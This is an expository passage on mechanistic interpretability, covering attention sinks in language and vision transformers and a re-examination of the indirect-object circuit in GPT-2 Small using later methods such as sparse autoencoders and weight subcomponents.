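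An attention head can keep its combined value vector small by attending mostly to a token whose value vector is very short. If the first token gets 0.96 of the attention and its value vector has length 0.1, while the others have length at most 5, the combined vector has length at most about 0.3. Without this attention sink, its length could be as high as 5.

Researchers had described this behaviour by 2019, under names such as "null attention". The term "attention sink" comes from Xiao and colleagues, who in 2023 studied models that keep only a window of recent tokens in memory. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) recount in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that such models perform well only if they also keep the sink tokens. Xiao and colleagues also proposed that the first token absorbs attention that a head does not need elsewhere. The first token is convenient for this because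 every later token can attend to it.

A head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google language model, works much like the example above. Barbero and colleagues found that it attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker that opens the text. In their example, the apostrophe has the largest value and the opening marker has the smallest, so the head has a large effect when the previous token is an apostrophe and very little effect otherwise.

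### How common sinks are

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. They applied this measure to texts of 64 tokens, to random tokens, and to a single token repeated throughout:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
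| GPT-2 XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

Nearly every head in the newer models has a sink by this measure, so "attention sink head" is a poor description of a specialised role. A head can meet the 30% threshold even when most of its attention goes elsewhere.

In Llama-3-8B, the first token has an unusually long residual-stream vector but short keys and values. It still gets high attention scores because its key vector points in nearly the same direction as most queries. Gu and colleagues compare this to a bias, a fixed amount that the head adds to one score regardless of the query.

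This also explains the zeros in the last column. Mistral and Llama use rotary position encoding, which adds nothing to the residual stream, so a text made of one repeated token gives every position the same vector. The first token is then indistinguishable from the others, and attention spreads over all the copies. GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream, which keeps the first token distinct.

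Gu and colleagues found that attention sinks emerge during training, between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 in models with about 60 million non-embedding parameters. They found no sinks when they trained on too little data, and fewer with a low learning rate. The sink's position also depends on the training data and the loss function, so the first position is not special in itself.

How attention sinks form also varies between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sinks in that model to specific components and concludes that other models can lack any one of them and still have sinks. A circuit found in GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence about what causes sinks in Llama.

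### Sinks as a limit on mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks let single heads stay mostly inactive and also limit how much information attention mixes between tokens. Many layers of mixing can make the tokens' vectors too similar to tell apart. A head that puts 0.95 of its attention on the first token has only 0.05 left for all the others, so it passes on little of their information.

To test this, they changed one word in a text, for example from "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. The change affected the other tokens' vectors much more when they removed the opening marker. This is good evidence that the marker limits mixing in the trained model, but weaker evidence about why training produces sinks, because Gemma had learned to rely on the marker and removing it disturbs many heads at once.

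Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. They report support for both predictions from the Llama 3.1 models and from models they trained themselves. In the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the opening marker. Gu and colleagues had compared five model families and found that larger models tended to have more sinks only in Pythia, so the relation with size may depend on the model family or on how sinks are measured.

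### Sinks that write something

An attention pattern can't show whether a sink has an effect, because the effect also depends on the sink token's value. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish sinks that suppress a head's output from sinks that send the same vector to many tokens, a behaviour they call broadcasting.

A bound on the sink's value $v_s$ helps to distinguish them. Suppose the sink gets at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention, the head's output has length at most $\delta$, and no value is longer than $V$. Then

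$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

If a head puts 90% of its attention on the sink, its output has length at most 0.4, and no value vector is longer than 5, then the sink's value vector has length at most (0.4 + 0.5) / 0.9 = 1. A head that attends strongly to one token can therefore have a small output only if that token's value vector is small. A broadcasting sink has a value vector of normal length, and the vectors that the receiving tokens get from it differ in length but point in nearly the same direction.

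Fesser and colleagues found both kinds in DINOv2, a vision transformer whose tokens are mostly image patches. Suppressing sinks were concentrated in early and middle layers and had values less than a fifth of the usual length. Broadcasting sinks were concentrated in deeper layers. The researchers then changed the sinks and measured the effect on the final representation of the image patches:

| Change | Suppressing sink | Broadcasting sink |
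|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | little effect | large effect |
| Use the sink's value from another image | little effect | fairly small effect |
| Use the value of an ordinary token | large effect | large effect |
| Remove attention to the sink | large effect | large effect |

The second row limits what "broadcasting" can mean here. If the sink's value vector from another image works almost as well, the vector contains little information about the particular image and acts more like a constant that the head adds to many tokens.

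This distinction helps interpret Lorsa's sink components. He et al. list three in Pythia-160M, numbered 4.4388, 7.862 and 10.4066. They show that 10.4066 attends to the marker that opens the text. But Lorsa doesn't need a component for doing nothing, because it switches off most of its heads at each token.

The opening marker can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same in every text. A Lorsa head that attends only to the marker therefore adds a constant direction whenever it is active, with a strength that depends on how much attention the marker gets. This could be a useful signal, for example that a head found no match, or it could just reproduce the part of the layer's output that never changes. Testing this in the original model would require removing that direction from its heads' outputs without changing where they attend.

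### Removing sinks

If sinks result from the rule that attention weights must add up to one, relaxing the rule should prevent them. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. No sinks emerged in models of up to a billion parameters.

Miller's proposal from 2023, which *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, keeps the softmax but adds a constant to its denominator. With a constant of 1, the weights become

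$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_{j'} e^{s_{ij'}}}$$

Three tokens with scores of −5 would then get about 2% of the attention in total, instead of 100%, so the head would not need a sink to stay nearly inactive.

A third design adds a gate, which multiplies the attention output by a learned factor and can therefore suppress it directly. Fesser and colleagues trained large vision transformers with and without the gate. It reduced suppressing sinks from 0.25 per image to none but increased broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. When they also added a separate path for information shared by all tokens, and penalised attention for carrying such information, broadcasting sinks fell to 0.53.

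Models with fewer sinks weren't always more accurate. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, was 60.2% for the ordinary model, 61.0% with the gate and 60.6% with both changes. The separate path without a gate left the fewest broadcasting sinks, 0.04 per image, but accuracy fell to 54.9%. Adding registers, extra tokens that belong to no part of the image, mostly moved the sinks to them.

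### Component, default state or by-product

The sigmoid result is the best evidence that sinks are a by-product of the architecture. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims that softmax models need sinks for tasks in which a head should act only after a trigger. But the need for a head to do nothing before the trigger comes from the task, and softmax only determines how a model meets it. A gated model can meet it without a sink.

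For heads like the apostrophe head, the sink is best described as a default state. The same is true of head 1.5 in GPT-2 Small and of many induction heads, which attend to the first token when there is no match. Treating the sink as a separate component would be misleading for these heads, since each head's main function includes determining when it is inactive.

Some heads may be inactive almost all the time. In one version of DINOv2, certain heads had sinks for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never did. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* cites evidence that sinks in language models are concentrated in specialised heads in redundant parts of the network, and examines whether developers can remove those heads safely. If removing a head does little harm, the head contributes little on the texts used for testing, but it might still respond to a rare trigger.

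Removing the sink token is a different intervention because it forces every head that attends to that token by default to attend to others. This can severely damage ordinary language models. Masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in blanks over several steps, are more robust to it. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which the sinks moved between steps and masking the strongest ones caused only minor losses.

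A sink should count as a separate component only if the vector it writes affects the model. The broadcasting sinks in DINOv2 meet this condition. In Llama-3-8B, the first token has short value vectors, which suggests that suppression is more common in language models, but an average over heads could hide a minority that broadcast. Setting the first token's value vector to zero in one head at a time, while leaving the attention weights unchanged, would help find them.

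### How sinks distort averages

Suppose a head attends to the first token at 95 positions out of 100 and to an apostrophe at the other five, each time with a weight of 0.95. On average, it gives the apostrophe less than 5% of its attention. A head that gave the apostrophe 5% at every position would have nearly the same average but behave very differently.

Average attention distance is even more misleading. At the 500th token, a head that puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token and 0.1 on the previous token has an average distance of about 449 tokens. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, nearly all the information the head moves comes from the previous token.

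The same problem affects comparisons between heads, since two heads with unrelated functions look alike if both usually attend to the first token. In the translation model NLLB-200, the sinks are language tags and punctuation marks. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) recommends filtering them out before using attention weights to align words or compare texts.

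Filtering out the sink can create a new error if the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to one. A head with 0.98 on the sink, 0.015 on one word and 0.005 on another would appear to give 75% of its attention to the first of those words, although it hardly attends to either. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector the head would write from that token avoids both problems. A sink with a tiny value then counts for little, a broadcasting sink keeps its full weight, and a resting head shows almost no output.

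## The indirect-object circuit re-examined

Induction depends on two kinds of head and succession mostly on one. The indirect-object circuit is harder to decompose because it combines 26 heads in GPT-2 Small, including previous-token heads, induction heads and the copy suppression head 10.7. Wang, Variengien and colleagues mapped the circuit head by head in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Later researchers have often tested new methods on it, which lets them compare their results with this detailed earlier account.

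### The task

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. John, the subject, appears twice, so a simple rule gives the right answer: find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one left.

Wang and colleagues generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, using both orders of the two names. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other one. The average was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other. The model gave the correct name the higher score in 99.3% of sentences.

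Later papers report lower success rates for the same model, such as 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The scoring may explain the gap, since a model can assign "Mary" a higher probability than "John" and still assign a higher one to another word, such as "the".

### The circuit as a map of heads

Wang and colleagues sorted the heads into seven classes. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject.

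| Class | Heads | Main attention in the example | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | from "went" to the first "John" | record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | from the second "John" to the first | signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | from the second "John" to "went" | provide the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from "to" to the second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
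| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from "to" to "Mary" | make "Mary" more likely |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | from "to" to "Mary" | make "Mary" less likely |
| Backup name mover | eight heads in the last three layers | varies | replace the name movers after ablation |

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the model's output with path patching, replacing each head's output with its output on sentences with three unrelated names. When they patched only the direct path from each head to the model's output, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

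The first three heads gave the correct name 59% of their attention on average. To check that the heads copy names, the researchers passed name vectors through each head's OV circuit. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Next, patching the paths into the name movers' queries identified the four S-inhibition heads. Without the normal signal from these heads, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". Patching the S-inhibition heads' values then identified the duplicate-token and induction heads, and patching the induction heads' keys identified the previous-token heads.

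When Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all heads outside the circuit with their averages, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But they then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the original 3.56, so the circuit omits something the model can use. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

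The map also leaves out the MLPs, although the model couldn't do the task when the researchers removed every MLP after the first layer.

### A signal about position

Path patching can show that one head depends on another without showing what information passes between them. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals to the name movers. The token signal identifies the repeated name, and the position signal indicates where it first occurred.

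To separate them, the researchers took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserted them into the original run. For example, swapping the first two names inverts the position signal but leaves the token signal unchanged. The logit difference changed as follows:

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
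| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

If $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted token signal, then

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

The position signal therefore affects the model's preference more than twice as much as the token signal does. When both signals are inverted, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it originally preferred "Mary".

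It was less clear what the position signal encodes. Adding text before the names made no difference, so the signal can't encode a token's absolute position. Wang and colleagues expected it to encode mostly the distance between the two occurrences of "John", but they left the question open.

### Before or after "and"

Kissane and colleagues returned to this question with the attention-output SAE for layer 5, which contains induction head 5.5. They ablated the SAE's features one at a time and found three whose ablation noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three were active on repeated tokens, but they differed in whether the token's earlier occurrence came before or after "and". This suggested that the model tracks the repeated name's earlier position relative to "and" rather than distance. If John is the repeated name, the model would record that it came after "and" in "Mary and John"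 and before "and" in "John and Mary".

They tested this on the original model without the SAE. At the second "John", they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 with those from an altered sentence. In one version, they changed all the names and added text at the beginning and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". In the other, they changed only "and" to "alongside".

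The first version kept 93% of the logit difference and the second only 43%, where 0% is the result of setting these outputs to zero. If the signal were the distance between the two occurrences, the first version should have caused the larger drop. The result for "alongside" also counts against a more general signal, such as "this was the second name in the sentence", because changing the word would not have affected it.

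This is strong evidence against the distance explanation, and it doesn't depend on whether the SAE's features are faithful. It is weaker evidence that the exact word "and" matters. The model might represent whether a name comes first or second in a joined pair, but do so less reliably when the joining word is "alongside". Testing "or", "with" and a comma would help distinguish these possibilities.

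The original experiments couldn't have revealed the difference because every template joined the two names with "and". Swapping the names changed their order and also moved the repeated name to the other side of "and". The measurements in the table still hold, but they fit both explanations.

The induction heads could easily pick up the order of the names. At the second "John", they attend to the token after the first "John". That token is "and" in "John and Mary went", but "went" in "Mary and John went". A head that copied something about the attended token would therefore give different outputs for the two orders. Replacing whole layers doesn't test this explanation, because it affects every head in them.

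### Tracing signals between heads

Path patching requires altered sentences, and changing one head can cause others to compensate. Franco and Crovella avoided both problems by tracing the circuit from a single run on each unaltered sentence. Most earlier heads write something into the space that a later head reads, so the researchers considered only the few singular directions that account for the later head's attention score.

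Suppose these directions are $u_k$ on the query side, with strengths $\sigma_k$, and an earlier head adds the vector $o$ to the receiving token. The earlier head's contribution is then

$$c = \sum_k \sqrt{\sigma_k}\,(u_k \cdot o)$$

The square root divides each direction's strength equally between the query and key sides. If two directions have strengths of 4 and 1, and $o$ extends 3 along the first and 1 along the second, the contribution is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. A much longer vector perpendicular to both directions contributes nothing, even if it is important to other heads.

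Franco and Crovella combined these contributions into a graph of the circuit. For each later head, the method usually picked out a few earlier heads, generally including those already known to connect to it. Intervening on the links generally affected the model's performance on the task. The graph also showed redundant paths in more detail than earlier studies had.

These results support the older map of which heads communicate and add redundant paths that ablation can easily miss. But the trace also has gaps, because it leaves out MLPs and includes a head only when that head puts more than half of its attention on one token. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads put an average of 51% of their attention on the repeated name, so this rule probably excludes many of these heads' weaker responses.

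### Inside a name mover head

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, asked whether all of a head's singular directions contribute to its role. They split the QK and OV circuits of every head, and the MLP matrices, into singular directions and multiplied each by a number between 0 and 1. Training pushed these numbers towards zero while keeping the model's predictions close to the original.

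About 9% of the directions were enough to keep most of the behaviour, with the model's accuracy on the task falling from 79% to 70%. Heads from the known circuit kept several strong directions, while the others kept almost none. This confirms the choice of heads and suggests that each uses only a small part of its capacity for this task.

Ahmad and colleagues then examined name mover head 9.6. One direction separates names from actions, with average values of 3.52 for names and −4.44 for words such as "went" and "gave". A second also responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention. In one sentence, "Kevin" had a value of 5.22 the first time it appeared and 2.07 when repeated. A third direction responds overwhelmingly to the first token in the text.

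These subfunctions could all be parts of one job, though the researchers describe them as distinct. A head that copies names has to find them, and the direction for the first token may serve as its attention sink. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5, by contrast, has unrelated jobs.

The first direction doesn't select the right name either. In "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", the correct answer is "Jerry", but the values are nearly equal, at 2.87 for "Jerry" and 2.78 for "Mary", so the choice must depend on other directions. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully established what each direction causes the model to do.

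### Subcomponents along the circuit

Cao and colleagues followed the sentence about Mary and John through the circuit using subcomponents of the weights. They relied on the 2022 map to choose heads and token pairs, then looked for the subcomponents with the largest contributions:

| Head | What its attention depends on | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (duplicate-token) | "John" at both tokens | a signal for repeated names and other tokens |
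| 5.5 (induction) | a name and a token that follows a name | signals that indicate induction |
| 8.6 (S-inhibition) | a preposition and a name or pronoun, especially a repeated one | signals about male and female pronouns, and that a name comes next |
| 9.6 (name mover) | a preposition or a verb connected to a person, and a name | a signal for female names and against male ones |

Signals from heads 3.0 and 5.5 were among the strongest contributors to the values of head 8.6, and head 8.6 contributed to the queries of head 9.6. Negative name mover 11.10 received much the same input. The links therefore run in the order that Wang and colleagues described.

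The researchers tested the signal from head 3.0 on random tokens followed by the same tokens in a different order. The subcomponent responded more strongly to the repeats than any other subcomponent that draws substantially on this head. This is evidence that it detects duplicates in general, not just in the single sentence about John.

They also deleted pairs of query and key subcomponents from the weights and recomputed the heads' attention. Head 5.5 stopped attending to "went", head 8.6 attended much less to the second "John", and head 9.6 attended less to "Mary". This is good evidence for what the attention depends on, but it covers only attention patterns, so it doesn't show how much the model's answer would change.

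The explanation for head 5.5 must also be incomplete. In that explanation, the head matches a name with a token that follows a name, but this describes both "and", which follows "Mary", and "went", which follows "John". The head attends to "went", so something must distinguish the two names. The subcomponents may respond more strongly to some names than to others, or weaker subcomponents may distinguish them. Cao and colleagues found no subcomponent for "token after 'John'" and suggest that using more subcomponents might reveal one.

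### No subcomponent for "Mary"

The same problem is more serious in the name mover, head 9.6. At the token "Mary", the head's most important value subcomponent represents something like "female" or "woman". This subcomponent strengthens an output subcomponent that predicts a woman's name and weakens one that predicts a man's name. Cao and colleagues found no subcomponent specific to "Mary".

A signal for women's names can explain why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it predicts "Mary" rather than "Susan". The original head evidently distinguishes individual names, since it passed the copying test on them. The decomposition has therefore missed a subcomponent, and this doesn't show that the head copies only gender.

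The head may represent "Mary" through a combination of subcomponents, much as several Lorsa heads together identify the number 36. Or the decomposition may have missed a weaker signal because it often occurs together with the stronger gender signal. A prompt with two women's names would be a better test. In "When Mary and Susan went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", a signal for women's names would support both candidates equally, so a decomposition would have to find what distinguishes them to explain the answer.

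### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

Researchers know which facts matter for this task, so they can also build a dictionary by hand, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) did in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Such a supervised dictionary has one direction for each value of a chosen property, such as "Mary" for the indirect object. One way to find a direction is to average the activations over all sentences where the property has that value, then subtract the average over all sentences.

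Makelov and colleagues compared these supervised dictionaries with SAEs on reconstructing activations, interpretability and control of the model. To test control, a researcher might remove the direction for "Mary", add the one for "Susan" and check whether the model behaves as if the name had changed. The supervised dictionaries did well on all three measures. SAEs also found interpretable features for the task, but those features were less effective for controlling the model.

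The comparison revealed two kinds of error. In the first, which the researchers call feature occlusion, a slightly stronger property hid another that also mattered. In the second, an SAE split a property with only two values into many features that were harder to interpret. Occlusion might explain the missing "Mary" subcomponent, although Cao and colleagues used a different method.

Supervised dictionaries work well, which shows that simple directions can represent the relevant facts, so the SAEs' errors can't all be due to the use of directions. But a supervised dictionary only contains the properties that researchers thought of. If every sentence joins the names with "and", a direction for name order will work equally well whether the model tracks the order of the names or which side of "and" each name is on. The SAE in layer 5 was useful because nobody had to propose this distinction beforehand.

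### Confirmed, refined or contradicted

The later results affect different parts of the 2022 account:

| Earlier claim | Later evidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token and induction heads supply the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers | singular-vector traces and subcomponents find the same links | confirms |
| The model uses a few particular heads for the task | a few singular directions in those heads preserve most of the behaviour | confirms and refines |
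| Name movers attend to names and copy them | separate directions help find names, but no subcomponent identifies "Mary" | refines the attention, leaves the copying unexplained |
| The position signal is probably the distance between the repeated names | changing the distance matters little, changing "and" matters a lot | contradicts |

The confirmation in the first row is partly independent. Franco and Crovella's method finds links without using the older map, whereas Cao and colleagues started from that map and were unlikely to discover an entirely different circuit. Anyone who develops a method on a famous example may also keep adjusting the method until it recovers the expected answer.

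Kissane and colleagues' result contradicts only a guess by Wang and colleagues about what the heads communicate. The duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads are still part of the circuit, so the main findings of the original paper still hold.

Wang and colleagues speculated that negative name movers help the model hedge against mistakes. McDougall and colleagues reached a broader explanation of one of these heads, 10.7, which they called copy suppression. They did so by studying the whole head on more kinds of text, without dividing it into smaller components.

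### One small model and one kind of sentence

The 15 templates differ in wording but have much the same structure. Each joins two names with "and", repeats one of them, and stops where the other should follow. A small addition can make the model behave in ways the original explanation doesn't cover. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%.

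This fits the claim that the model relies on detecting duplicates. But the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis doesn't cover. Subcomponents found in one ordinary sentence can't show how the heads resolve this conflict.

The labels given to heads are also specific to the task. Head 10.2 is a backup name mover in this circuit, while Kissane and colleagues found in their survey that it repeats digits and continues web addresses. A component that explains how the head responds to names may have no part in the other two behaviors.

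Larger models may organise the task differently. In a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly affected the answer, but not all of these heads attended to the two names. The circuit found in GPT-2 Small therefore cannot be assumed to hold even in a closely related model.

The "and" experiment shows that a carefully tested map of heads can include the right connections but misdescribe the information they carry. Estimating how often this happens would require similar tests on other tasks and models, with sentences varied enough to separate explanations that fit the original templates equally well.
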